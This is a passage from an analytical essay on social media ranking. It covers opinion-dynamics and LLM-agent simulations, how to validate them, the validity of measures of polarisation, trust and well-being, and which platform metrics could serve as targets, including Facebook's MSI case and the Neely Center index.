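Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), in *Segregation Before Polarization*, simulate 500 users who each follow about 15 others at random. Every user has an opinion between −1 and 1. At each step, a user does the following:

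1. She sees the latest posts from the accounts she follows and up to ten recommended posts. Each post carries an opinion, and she ignores any that is 0.45 or more away from her own.
2. She moves towards the average of the remaining posts.
3. With a fixed probability, she unfollows an account she disagrees with and follows the author of a recommended post she agrees with.
4. She posts her own opinion or reposts something she agrees with.

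The second step uses this rule:

new opinion = old opinion + α × average of (opinion in post − old opinion)

The number α sets how easily people are influenced. Suppose α is 0.2 and a user whose opinion is at 0.10 sees posts at 0.20, 0.50 and −0.50. The last is 0.60 away from her opinion, so she ignores it. The other two are 0.10 and 0.40 away, or 0.25 on average, so she moves by 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, to 0.15. If she had counted the third post, she would have moved slightly the other way, to about 0.093.

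Zhao and colleagues compare a recommender that picks the posts closest to a user's opinion with one that picks posts by people who follow many of the same accounts. With the first, the network typically splits into like-minded groups before opinions diverge, and polarisation develops later but becomes stronger. With the second, opinions usually diverge before the network splits.

The update rule may explain this. Opinions are evenly spread at the start, so a user in the middle finds about 45 per cent of randomly chosen posts close enough to her own opinion to consider, or those from about seven of the 15 accounts she follows. If the recommender adds ten posts that almost match her opinion, they barely change it, but they count in the average and reduce the influence of the other seven by more than half. Her opinion therefore changes slowly while she keeps replacing accounts she disagrees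 with.

The result depends on the assumed 0.45 limit. If people took every post into account, nobody would unfollow anyone, and opinions would converge with either recommender. The model also assumes that people's opinions move only towards what they read, so it cannot represent the reaction found in the experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, where hostile posts made people colder towards the other party.

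Simulations with other plausible rules can give different results. Zhao and colleagues find that reposting strengthens echo chambers. In Davidson and Ye's *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics* (2025), a recommender serves users a fixed set of videos, and promoting viral ones can reduce polarisation. One likely reason is that popular videos reach people of all opinions, whereas the users in Zhao and colleagues' model repost only what they agree with. Simulations, like audits, also need a named baseline. *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (Veider, Jäger and Tang, 2026) finds that recommending friends of friends breaks a network into many small echo chambers, compared with letting people link to anyone who shares their opinion. This does not contradict Zhao and colleagues, who compare a similar recommender with one that matches opinions.

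### A network of language models

Researchers can simulate users with a language model instead of hand-written rules. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, gave 500 simulated users profiles based on respondents to a large American election survey. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, generated each user's posts and selected what they reposted and whom they followed. Every timeline had ten posts, five from followed accounts and five from other users, with a preference for posts with many reposts.

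The simulated network soon resembled real social networks. About 92 per cent of links joined users on the same political side, and a tenth of posts received 90 per cent of reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was 0.11 and ranged from 0.01 to 0.14 between runs.

Larooij and Törnberg then tested six reforms, each in a more extreme form than a real platform would be likely to adopt:

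| Reform | Main result |
|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts in chronological order | Attention much more equal, but partisan users gained more influence |
| Show less of the most reposted content | Attention somewhat more equal |
| Show more from the other party | Little change |
| Promote empathetic and well-reasoned posts | Same-side links fell to about 87%; partisans lost their advantage; attention slightly less equal |
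| Hide counts of followers and reposts | Little change, though users reposted and followed more |
| Hide biographies | Little change |

*Can We Fix Social Media?* suggests that problems such as political sorting and unequal attention come mainly from the basic design of social media, in which people discover accounts through emotional reposts, rather than from algorithms. The simulation supports this for political sorting, which persisted after the switch to a chronological feed, but not for unequal attention. The baseline platform already used a simple form of engagement-based ranking, filling half of each timeline with popular posts. Without that ranking, the most-followed user had 56 followers instead of 203.

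Even the result on sorting depends on how well the language model imitates people. A model told to act as a Republican may follow other Republicans more reliably than a real Republican would. The researchers repeated the basic simulation with two other language models and saw the same patterns, but all three models could share this bias. They call their findings a starting point for further work. The simulation also tracked only who followed and reposted whom, so it cannot show whether any reform would make people less hostile.

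Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, compared one of their simulated results with an experiment on people. When they put two news posts into feeds of 40 posts, the share of simulated users' likes, comments, reposts and follows that went to news rose from 1 to 8 per cent. In the human experiment, each extra percentage point of news in the feed had a similar effect, though that study measured viewing. When they moved the two posts to the top of the feed, the share rose to 41 per cent, but they had no human result to compare with this. A language model takes in all 40 posts at once, while a person scrolls and stops, so there is little reason to assume that both respond to position in the same way. Li and colleagues recommend using such simulations to choose which ideas to test on people, not to replace the tests.

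### From an experiment to a population

A simulation can also start from measured effects on individuals and calculate their combined effect across a network, which can be much larger or smaller. Suppose a warning makes everyone 34 per cent less likely to share a rumour. If each share leads to 0.9 more on average, the rumour gets about 10 shares in all, and the warning cuts that to 2.5, a fall of three-quarters. If each share leads to 3 more, a standard epidemic formula predicts that the rumour reaches 94 per cent of the network without the warning and 79 per cent with it, a fall of a sixth.

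Furutani, Shibahara and Akiyama (2026), in *The Impact of Micro-level User Interventions on Macro-level Misinformation Spread*, made this calculation with data from Twitter. Their network has 14,991 accounts. When one account shares a false story, each follower who has not yet shared it does so with probability

p = η × s

Here s is the follower's susceptibility, measured by the share of their news links that had led to unreliable sites. The number η is how contagious the story is, and the researchers chose its value so that simulated stories spread like real ones. They took the effects of interventions from survey experiments, in which Community Notes reduced people's stated willingness to share false posts by 34 per cent. Prompts to think about accuracy or pause before sharing reduced it by 14 per cent, and lessons about manipulation techniques by 20 per cent.

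In the simulation, each of these measures alone reduced the total spread by only about 5 to 10 per cent, and all three together reduced it by 18 per cent. Community Notes had a small effect mainly because notes arrive late. Engagement with a post halves in about 80 minutes, but notes appear several days later on average, so the researchers assumed that a note arrives after 80 per cent of the spread has happened. Even a perfect note could then prevent only the last 20 per cent. Reducing that part by 34 per cent prevents about 7 per cent of the total.

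This is a more useful forecast than "notes reduce sharing by a third", because readers can see which inputs it depends on and check them. Some of those inputs are doubtful. Furutani and colleagues estimated η from 288 posts that had spread unusually widely in 2010, on a network with about 49 links per account, and then applied it to a network with about 289. Both choices make false stories more contagious in the model, which makes every intervention look weaker. Interventions might work better on ordinary posts, although the delay would still limit the effect of notes. The model may also overstate the effect of interventions, because people may share things that they tell a survey they would not.

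Field data have not settled whether Community Notes curb misinformation. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes one study in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61 per cent on average, and a later analysis by the same researchers that found no effect on engagement with misinformation.

### When a simulation counts as evidence

Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend combining simulations with experiments and observational data, since no single method can establish effects on a society. This requires a way to tell whether a simulation is accurate or only seems plausible. Larooij and Törnberg's *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) reviewed how researchers check simulations that use language models. Of the 35 papers reviewed, 22 mainly tested whether the simulated users were believable, according to *Mechanism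 Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026). At worst, researchers asked a language model to judge its own believability. Even if simulated users write posts that read like real tweets, that does not show they would respond to a new ranking as people would.

Comparing simulations with real behaviour is a better test. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) checks whether a model can predict how a particular person replied to a particular post. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) recreates a technology forum on Voat, a site similar to Reddit, to see whether the same patterns of activity emerge. A model that passes either test can imitate people under the existing design, but it may not predict how they would behave under a new ranking, which a regulator considering such a change needs to know.

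The most relevant test of a model is therefore whether it predicts the result of an intervention that the modeller did not use to build it. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) came close to this test in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. They measured how people clicked on and highlighted news stories in one experiment, and used the results to simulate different rankings. The simulation predicted that personalised rankings that reward highlighting would lead people to read more extreme and more divided news. A second experiment, in which participants' clicks changed what later participants saw, confirmed the prediction. However, this experiment changed personalisation and the reward for highlighting together, so only the simulation separates their effects. It also measured only what people read, not what they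 came to believe.

Researchers could test a model of a whole platform in a similar way. In Facebook's experiment on replies to Stories, the drop in replies received showed up only when the company randomised clusters of users instead of individuals. If a model reproduced the results of both kinds of randomisation without having been fitted to either, its prediction of the effect of a full launch would deserve some trust. A model that matched only the result for individual randomisation might have left out users' influence on one another, which is the reason for simulating a network.

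A simulation's conclusion should also hold under reasonable changes to the model. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that such checks should be a condition of any scientific claim. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), the effect of repeating a post depended on which language model simulated the users. If a ranking reduces polarisation with one language model and raises it with another, the simulation does not establish how the ranking affects polarisation.

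Models of reach could pass these tests fairly soon, because platforms record every share and can compare a forecast with what happened after a launch. It will be much harder to build models of trust or hostility that pass, because researchers can compare them with small experiments on individuals but have almost no measurements of what happens when the feed changes for a whole society.

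## What measures of polarisation, trust and well-being capture

An experiment can measure precisely how much a new feed changed a survey score without showing whether anything people care about has changed. That depends on the measure's construct validity, which is how well it captures what it is meant to measure. Interpreting the result also requires judging which direction is better. Hardly anyone wants more depression, but a fall in trust can be a sensible response to a corrupt government.

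### What the thermometer records

The gap between a person's thermometer ratings of the two parties narrows by 10 degrees if the person rates the other party 10 degrees higher or their own party 10 degrees lower. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, each of these changes accounted for about half of the narrowing.

Some researchers measure only dislike of the other side, and the choice of measure can change the conclusion. *Appraising Measurements of Affective Polarisation in Multiparty Systems* compares several measures in the Low Countries. People who disliked the other side more, or wanted more distance from it, were less satisfied with democracy. The gap between ratings had no such link with satisfaction, but people with a larger gap were more inclined to vote, so a researcher who used only the gap might conclude that polarisation has some benefit for democracy.

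The ratings also depend on whom people have in mind. The political scientists Druckman and Levendusky found that people who answer questions about the other party think of its politicians more than its voters, and are more hostile when the question is about politicians. According to *(Mis)estimating Affective Polarization*, by Druckman, Klar and colleagues, people picture committed ideologues and so misjudge how extreme and politically active the other party's typical voters are. If a new feed shows a Democrat fewer posts by furious Republican activists, she may start to picture a Republican neighbour instead and give a warmer rating. The feed would then have corrected her picture of Republicans, which is worthwhile, without changing how she feels about the activists or the neighbour.

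The index that Stray and colleagues used in the Challenge also includes questions about social distance, such as how comfortable someone would be with a friend from the other party. Druckman and Levendusky found that these questions measure something different from the other common ones, so a fall in the index could mean warmer feelings, more willingness to mix, or both. Campos and Federico (2026), in *A New Measure of Affective Polarization*, propose nine questions that separately measure how much people see opponents as alien, dislike them and see them as immoral. A feed with fewer accusations of immorality might affect only the last of these.

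### Whether dislike erodes democratic norms

People worry about dislike mainly because of what it might lead to. A voter who detests the other party may let her own party break the rules to keep it out of power.

Kingzette, Druckman and colleagues made this case in *How Affective Polarization Undermines Support for Democratic Norms* (2021), using American surveys. In 2019, with a Republican president, strongly polarised Republicans tended to oppose constitutional limits on power, while strongly polarised Democrats supported them. In 2012, with a Democratic president, the pattern was reversed. Polarised voters seem to judge a rule by which party it restrains. But these are correlations, and among supporters of the party out of power, greater dislike of the other party went with stronger support for democratic norms.

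Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, tested the causal claim in five experiments with 12,341 Americans. In four of them, people played three rounds of a game with a partner who supposedly belonged to the other party. The partner could send the participant money, which the researchers tripled, and the participant then chose how much to return. The researchers controlled the partners' choices, so that some partners trusted participants with a large sum and others sent nothing, apparently because of the participants' party.

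Generous partners in the game made people much warmer towards the other party. Broockman and colleagues equate the change with reversing about three decades of rising polarisation. People also felt more comfortable dealing with the other party's supporters. Yet their support for democratic norms did not change, and neither did how loyal they remained to their own representative in Congress after seeing votes they disagreed with. The fifth experiment replaced the game with other exercises, such as thinking about a friend from the other party, to test whether the results depended on the game.

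Broockman and colleagues explain their result by saying that general feelings shape people's answers when they have no other basis for answering a question. Someone deciding how to vote can also consider the economy, the candidates' policies and her own past votes. Scientific American reports a similar result from an experiment with 8,385 people, in which brief online exercises reduced dislike but not anti-democratic attitudes.

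These experiments mostly made people less hostile for a few minutes. They cannot show whether decades of growing dislike have eroded democratic norms, because any damage might remain after the dislike fades.

Results from other countries are more mixed. University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes an experiment that Lars Erik Berntzen and colleagues ran with about 18,000 people in nine democracies. One group read that supporters of their favourite and least-liked parties have a lot in common, and then wrote down at least three similarities. This warmed their ratings of the least-liked party's supporters by almost four degrees on average. They became less willing to avoid those supporters or approve of discrimination against them, and more supportive of universal suffrage and the least-liked party's right to stand in elections. Support for aggression, satisfaction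 with democracy and intention to vote did not change.

The results vary too much between countries to support Berntzen's general conclusion that too much polarisation is dangerous. Some attitudes to democracy improved in Britain, Poland, Germany and Sweden, but not always the same ones. In the United States, ratings of opponents rose by about three degrees, which was not statistically significant, and the other outcomes hardly changed. In Italy, the exercise made people warmer towards their opponents but less supportive of compromise and democratic norms. The exercise could also have worked without reducing dislike, because reading that opponents are much like oneself is a reason to respect their rights whether or not one likes them.

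Affective polarisation therefore looks like a fair measure of how willing people are to mix with opponents, but a doubtful predictor of whether they will defend democratic rules. That prediction is most doubtful in the United States, where researchers have run nearly all the feed experiments. Stray and colleagues acknowledge this dispute in a footnote. They found a fall of 1.5 degrees, less than half the average change that Berntzen and colleagues achieved with a short writing task. Researchers who want to know whether a feed weakens democratic norms would do better to ask participants about those norms directly.

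### Support for violence

Survey estimates of how many Americans support political violence range from under 3 per cent to over 40 per cent. Much of the difference comes from the questions. In one common version, respondents rate how justified they feel it is for their party to use violence to advance its goals, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "a great deal". Researchers count every answer except "not at all" as support, so an inattentive respondent who picks at random has a four in five chance of being counted as a supporter.

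Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022), in *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, show that inattentive answers and vague questions can inflate measured support for violence. In one of their surveys, 31 per cent of respondents could not remember the state where an incident they had just read about took place. If nobody supported violence and that 31 per cent answered at random, with a four-in-five chance of choosing an answer counted as support, measured support would still be 24.8 per cent (0.31 × 0.8). When Westwood and colleagues described specific crimes and offered balanced answers, their median estimate was 2.9 per cent, compared with 18.5 per cent in earlier work. Nearly all respondents thought that the attacker should face criminal charges.

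Random answers also hide the effects of a feed. Suppose a new ranking cuts support among attentive people from 4 to 3 per cent. If 31 per cent of the sample still answer at random, the reported figure falls only from 27.6 to 26.9 per cent. A reduction of a quarter then appears as one of one-fortieth, which most experiments would miss.

Kalmoe and Mason, who developed the question, reply that violent views vary with the partisan context in both teams' data, so they reflect more than a general taste for aggression. That can be true even if the headline percentages are far too high. Ryan Kennedy and colleagues at Ohio State University later had an AI interviewer ask people to explain their answers. IDEA's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025) reports that most people who said yes had misunderstood the question, with some taking "force" to mean legal pressure, for example.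 The conversation may have changed some people's opinions, so it is an imperfect check on the original answers.

Even an accurate survey would measure only attitudes, and *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* cautions that people who express support for violence, or even willingness to commit it, will not necessarily act. Counting attacks avoids this problem, but attacks are rare. Westwood and colleagues cite 48 incidents of political violence in the United States in 2019. If there had been 60 the next year, the increase could easily have been due to chance.

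### When conflict is legitimate

Even if a platform could reliably reduce polarisation, it might not be right to do so, because democracies need conflict. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe distinguishes healthy "agonistic" conflict, in which opponents fight to win but accept each other's right to fight, from antagonistic conflict, in which they treat each other as enemies to destroy. She would also worry about a country where everybody agreed or kept quiet, because she thinks democracy requires a choice between real alternatives.

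Kreiss and McGregor (2023), in *A review and provocation*, argue that research on polarisation tends to ignore inequality. When a group demands equal treatment, those above it may feel their status is threatened and react, which increases polarisation. Their examples include Reconstruction after the American Civil War, the civil rights movement and Black Lives Matter. All three met fierce opposition, and Kreiss and McGregor credit them with moving the United States towards multiracial democracy. Someone judging the civil rights movement by a thermometer survey would have counted the backlash as a harm caused by the protests.

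Feeds raise the same problem. One ranking in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge marked posts down for moral outrage, among other things. It could rank a furious post about a police killing below a courteous one defending the police. People who are content with the status quo generally find it easier to stay courteous, so rewarding a calm tone can unintentionally favour those in power.

*The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media*, a 2023 essay by Jonathan Stray, Ravi Iyer and Helena Puig Larrauri, offers a reply. They accept that justice sometimes requires conflict. They want platforms to reward constructive conflict, in which people disagree about issues but recognise each other's dignity, rather than suppress conflict or judge which side is right. On this view, issue polarisation is not necessarily a problem, and affective polarisation is the better warning sign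 because a dispute becomes harder to settle once it is about who people are.

This answers the objection that reducing polarisation means making people agree. It only partly answers Kreiss and McGregor, because the thermometer does not show why someone feels cold towards a party. She may have believed lies about it, or the party may actually want to restrict her right to vote. In the second case, a platform would not help her by making her feel warmer towards the party.

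Kreiss and McGregor agree that polarisation is harmful in the extreme case, when groups no longer accept one another as legitimate or expect one another to hold fair elections. Both sides of the debate therefore have reason to prefer questions about whether opponents should be allowed to vote, organise and take office if they win. People can answer yes to all of these questions and still rate the other party as low as 10.

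### Trust that people deserve

Trust in other people and trust in institutions can move in opposite directions, because neighbours who stop trusting the police may come to rely more on one another. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, trust in other people rose, but this does not show that anyone trusted courts or newspapers more. The standard survey question on trust in other people also makes respondents choose between trusting most people and being very careful, although someone might reasonably do both.

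For trust in institutions, the harder problem is deciding whether a rise or a fall is better. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in her 2013 talk *What we don't understand about trust* that more trust is a foolish aim. Investors who trusted Bernard Madoff, who ran an enormous fraud, would have been better off trusting him less. In her view, people should try to trust those who are trustworthy, and only in the matters where they are. For example, she might trust a schoolteacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus.

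In a hypothetical survey, 60 per cent of a country's people trust an honest court, and the same share trust a corrupt ministry.

| | Trust the honest court | Trust the corrupt ministry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| After accurate reports about the ministry | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| After false rumours about the court | 30% | 60% | 45% |

Average trust falls by 15 points in both cases, but people's judgement improves with the accurate reports and worsens with the rumours. The difference between the two columns shows this, rising from 0 to +30 in the first case and falling from 0 to −30 in the second. The 2020 deactivation trial similarly tested whether people could tell true stories from false ones. Some of the fall in approval of governments as 3G coverage spread may also have reflected better judgement.

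To measure whether people's trust is deserved, researchers need evidence of trustworthiness that does not come from opinion surveys. Audits and court records may provide such evidence about corruption in a particular ministry. But people with different politics will disagree about how much trust "the media" or "the government" as a whole deserves.

Trust also depends on polarisation. Kelly (2025) combined national election studies with cross-national surveys and found that political trust is lower where affective polarisation is higher, but has little relation to how far apart people are ideologically. A survey experiment suggested that affective polarisation partly causes this lower trust. A feed that reduced affective polarisation might therefore raise trust in a government even if the government had become no more trustworthy.

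### Satisfaction, mood and symptoms

The OECD's guidelines on measuring subjective well-being, updated in 2025, distinguish between people's judgements of their lives, their feelings, and their sense of meaning or purpose. Studies of social media also use questionnaires about symptoms of illness.

| Measure | Typical question | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | How satisfied are you with your life as a whole, from 0 to 10? | An hour of irritation every evening |
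| Mood | How happy, worried or angry did you feel yesterday? | Whether the person thinks her life is going well |
| Symptoms | In the past two weeks, how often have you had little interest or pleasure in doing things? | Improvements among people who are already healthy |

Surveys taken while people scroll and surveys taken later can produce different results for the same feed. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, a platform would have counted removing hostile posts from view as a success if it surveyed users as they scrolled, but would have found no effect if it relied on the later survey. Symptom questionnaires are better at detecting harm than benefit, because many healthy people already score close to zero and have little room to improve.

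More well-being is usually better, but how a feed achieves it matters. People who left Facebook felt slightly better but knew less about the news. A feed that hid every report of a war would probably improve its users' mood, but some of them would rather know about the war. In their survey of values for recommender systems, Stray and colleagues warn that society may suffer if designers consider only the well-being of individuals. They add that entertaining posts can satisfy people's short-term needs while informative ones bring longer-term benefits.

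### Harm that an average hides

Suppose a new ranking lowers well-being by 1 SD for 2 per cent of users and raises it by 0.02 SD for the other 98 per cent. The average change is

0.02 × (−1) + 0.98 × 0.02 = −0.0004 SD

If 2 million of a platform's 100 million users became much worse off, the average would barely change. A trial would need about 98 million people in each group to detect that change, and the result would look negligible.

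The share of people doing very badly is more informative. If well-being follows a bell curve and the harmed users are a random 2 per cent, the share more than two standard deviations below the old average rises from 2.28 to 2.44 per cent. A study that could detect this rise would need about 128,000 people in each group, which a large platform could manage but outside researchers could not.

Identifying vulnerable people in advance helps far more than enlarging the sample. If researchers could pick out the vulnerable 2 per cent beforehand, a trial with roughly 16 of them in each group could detect a loss of 1 standard deviation. In practice they have to guess who is vulnerable, perhaps from age or a history of depression. If they search through dozens of subgroups after the trial, some will appear to be harmed purely by chance.

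Using the average also involves a moral judgement, because tiny gains for 49 people can almost fully offset a severe loss to one. Someone who cares most about the worst off would reject that judgement, however accurately the mean was estimated.

Averages can also hide radicalisation. *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* points out that the null results from the experiments with Meta concern average users, whereas escalation often works through especially vulnerable individuals. A feed could leave a country's average hostility unchanged and still push a few hundred people towards violence.

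### Comparing countries and years

In a randomised trial, both groups answer the same questions at the same time, so most effects of question wording cancel out, but they don't in comparisons between countries or over time.

Berntzen and colleagues asked people in all nine countries about the party supporters they liked least. In Brazil they asked about followers of Jair Bolsonaro, because he had changed parties so often. The least-liked group made up nearly half the electorate in the United States but less than a tenth in some countries, so a gap of 60 degrees could describe a country divided into two camps of similar size or one in which most people shun a small party. *Affective polarization in Europe* suggests that in multiparty systems researchers could often just measure hostility to other parties, which is easier than calculating a gap.

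A set of questions can also work better in one country than in another. Researchers use a statistic called alpha, normally between 0 and 1, to check whether answers to related questions go together, and they usually want at least 0.70. For the questions about aggression in the nine-country study, alpha was 0.88 in Britain but only 0.58 in Brazil, so the same score may not mean the same thing in both. Trust scores can also be hard to compare between countries. Delhey, Newton and Welzel found in *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?* (2011) that people in some East Asian countries think of a narrower circle of people when they answer the standard trust question, so their scores overstate how much they trust strangers.

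Changing how a survey is run can alter the trends it records. *Measuring affective polarization* (2026), a review in *Political Psychology*, lists the presence of an interviewer among the choices that can substantially alter results, so a survey that moves online may record a jump in hostility that did not occur. Question order also matters. The economist Angus Deaton found that Americans rated their lives more than half a point lower on a scale from 0 to 10 when Gallup had just asked them about politics. This is relevant to surveys about feeds, which often cover both politics and well-being.

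The standards people use to answer survey questions can also shift. Teenagers may report more anxiety than teenagers did 15 years ago because they are more anxious, or because they have learned to describe ordinary worry in clinical terms. Social media could contribute to either. A shift in standards can bias even a randomised trial if the new feed changes how people use the rating scale. Someone who has seen no insults for two months may rate a remark as hostile when she would once have ignored it.

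One partial remedy is to have everyone also rate the same fictional person, such as a man who sleeps badly and worries about his job. If the treated group rates him as more anxious than the control group does, its standards have changed, and researchers can adjust participants' ratings of themselves. The adjustment is correct only if people judge him by the standard they apply to themselves.

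## Which metrics could be defended as targets

A measure that works well in research can fail as a target. Researchers only record the score, but a company with a target changes its product until the score improves, and the easiest way to do that may not improve what the score stands for. This problem is called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who described it in monetary policy in the 1970s. The best-documented case on social media comes from Facebook.

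### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) between people over passive viewing of videos and articles. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented the change as good for users' well-being. In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported, based on leaked company documents, that Facebook had also been worried because users were commenting, liking and resharing less.

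Facebook gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a "significant" comment or message 30. It then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. It ranked posts partly by the interactions it expected them to produce, and used the points to judge its own success.

When a feed consists mostly of friends' news, a comment is a reasonable sign of a meaningful exchange. It becomes a worse sign once posts are ranked to attract comments, because people also comment when they are arguing. The following numbers are invented.

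| | Friendly posts (4 comments each) | Rows (20 comments each) | All comments | Friendly comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old feed | 95 | 5 | 480 | 380 |
| Feed ranked by comments | 70 | 30 | 880 | 280 |

The metric rises by 83 per cent while friendly comments fall by 26 per cent, even though nobody has cheated. Publishers and politicians may then notice which posts do well and write more that start arguments.

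Facebook's staff reported both problems, according to the Journal. They found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. A political party in Poland told the company that it had raised the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80 per cent because of the new ranking. That is weak evidence about the size of the effect, because the party was explaining its own behaviour. Facebook had better evidence on the "angry" reaction, whose weight it cut in stages from five times that of a like to zero by September 2020. The Washington Post reported that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and were as active as before.

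The metric also made problems with the ranking system harder to fix. In 2020, Facebook removed the boost it gave civic and health posts when it predicted that long chains of people would reshare them. The Journal reported that when staff proposed doing the same for other topics, Zuckerberg was open to testing the change but not to launching it if MSI fell materially. A Facebook vice-president told the newspaper that people will exploit any such system to some extent, and that the company employs staff to limit the damage.

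Giving up engagement metrics would not solve the problem, because a recommender system still has to optimise something. Stray and colleagues point out in their survey of values that a rule against false news does not determine which news the system should select.

### Six tests for a target

A target for a platform should pass six tests:

- **Validity:** it measures what it names.
- **Response:** it changes when the platform changes its product, and not mainly for other reasons.
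- **Speed:** it moves soon enough to guide decisions.
- **Resistance to gaming:** the platform cannot easily improve the score without improving the thing itself.
- **Verification:** outsiders can check it.
- **Acceptance:** people of opposed politics can agree that a better score is better.

The table applies them to seven candidates. The ratings are judgements, and some of them depend on how a regulator would write the rule.

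| Candidate | Validity | Response | Speed | Resistance to gaming | Verification | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National trust or polarisation | Disputed | Very weak | Years | High | Easy | Low |
| Users' well-being | Fair | Weak | Months | Medium | By survey | High |
| Reported bad experiences | Good for what users notice | Medium | Months | Medium | Easy | Fairly high |
| Exposure to defined harmful content or sequences | Depends on the definition | Strong | Days | Low if the platform sets the definition | Needs platform data | Varies by topic |
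| Divisiveness of content | Partial | Medium | Weeks | Low | Possible with donated feeds | Doubtful |
| Stated satisfaction | Good for users' wishes | Strong | Days | Medium | Needs platform access | Fairly high |
| Duties such as testing before launch | Good, but not an outcome | Complete | Immediate | Low | By audit | Fairly high |

National scores make the worst targets. There are doubts about what attitude scales capture, and a single platform's effect would be too small to distinguish from sampling error. If a country surveys 2,000 different people each year, chance alone can move the average by about 0.06 SD between two years, more than twice the 0.027 SD by which the rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced polarisation. If the national score did fall, nobody could tell whether the cause was Facebook, TikTok or an uneventful election.

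Users' well-being is a better goal, since hardly anyone opposes it. But leaving Facebook entirely improved people's emotional state by only 0.060 standard deviations, so most changes to a ranking would probably have smaller effects. A platform could detect effects that small in a large randomised experiment, but not by tracking its users' average well-being from year to year.

### Surveys of bad experiences

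Asking people what happened to them on a platform is easier than asking how their lives are going. The USC Neely Center's *Social Media Index* (2023) repeatedly surveys a nationally representative panel of 1,965 Americans about their experiences on platforms. Its four indicators are whether users experienced something that affected them badly, saw content they considered bad for the world, learned something useful, and felt a meaningful connection with others.

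Respondents answer each question yes or no for every service they say they have used in the past four weeks. A service's score on each question is the share of its users who answer yes. If 400 people in the panel used X and 120 of them reported a bad experience there, X's score is 30 per cent, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

The index needs no data from the companies. The Integrity Institute's *How Do Polish Adults Use and Experience Social Media?* used the same survey in Poland because the data that platforms publish are too coarse to show individual users' experiences. The index can also pick up experiences that don't break a platform's rules. *How User Experience Metrics complement "Content that Requires Enforcement"*, by the team behind the index, argues that human behaviour is too complex to sort into violating and not violating.

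The index has weaknesses as a target. Its yes-or-no question doesn't measure how often users have bad experiences. Suppose 10 per cent of users have a bad experience every day and another 20 per cent have one a month. If the platform cut the first group's bad experiences from 28 a month to two, the score would stay at 30 per cent. The score could also improve because unhappy users left. If 40 of the 120 unhappy X users did so, it would fall to 22 per cent, although nothing had improved for anyone who stayed.

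Changes over time are also hard to attribute. *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months* reports that users of Nextdoor, Facebook, TikTok and Reddit had fewer bad experiences than a year earlier, while those on Instagram and X did not. The difference could come from the platforms' decisions, the news, or who was still using each service. Using data up to January 2025, Motyl's *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years* found that bad experiences mostly held steady while positive ones increased on some platforms.

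The question about content that is "bad for the world" is open to political disagreement, because some people will see a justified complaint in a post that others find hateful. The question about personal experience is less open to it, since nobody has to agree on which post was at fault. A regulator could also require a score to improve among supporters of both main parties before counting the change as progress.

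### Users' stated satisfaction

Platforms can also ask users whether they liked a video and train the ranking on the answers. Meta tested such a model for Facebook's short videos on more than 10 million users, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model*. High ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ratings fell by 6.84 per cent, and engagement rose by 5.2 per cent. A platform can therefore raise satisfaction quickly and without losing business.

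Once a platform ranks by the answers to a survey question, those answers are no longer an independent check on the ranking. Facebook's Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI) metric had the same weakness. An outside body could reduce the problem by asking different questions of a sample that the platform doesn't choose.

Engagement carries some information about satisfaction. In Tech Policy Press' *Ranking content on signals other than user engagement*, Jonathan Stray argues that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. Harm to other people is a harder problem because a user may be satisfied with posts that attack a minority. When Milli and colleagues built feeds from the tweets users most wanted to see, attacks on the other political side were about as common as in Twitter's own ranking.

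### The polarization footprint

Build Up, a peacebuilding organisation, tried to measure divisive content directly. Its researchers recruited 5,000 people in Kenya, 1,000 on each of five platforms, and collected the first 100 posts in each person's feed and up to 100 comments on each post. Build Up's *Polarization Footprint Method* (2025) describes three scores.

*Attitude polarisation* is the share of posts and comments that stereotype, dehumanise or vilify a group, treat an individual as representative of a group, or call for violence. Three trained annotators read each item in a random sample. If any of them considers an item polarising, the whole team labels it and the majority decides, with ties going to the milder label. Under their rules, saying that one tribe is smarter than all others is definitely polarising, saying that a tribe is smart is potentially polarising, and saying that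 its members are great dancers is neither. Both definite and potential cases count towards the score.

*Norm polarisation* is the share of threads containing such language in which nobody challenges it. Two experts read the threads and decide.

*Interaction polarisation* measures how well one can predict which accounts a person sees from the other accounts in the person's feed. For the 100 most widely seen accounts on each platform, Build Up calculates the total correlation:

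total correlation = sum of the uncertainty about each account − uncertainty about all of them together

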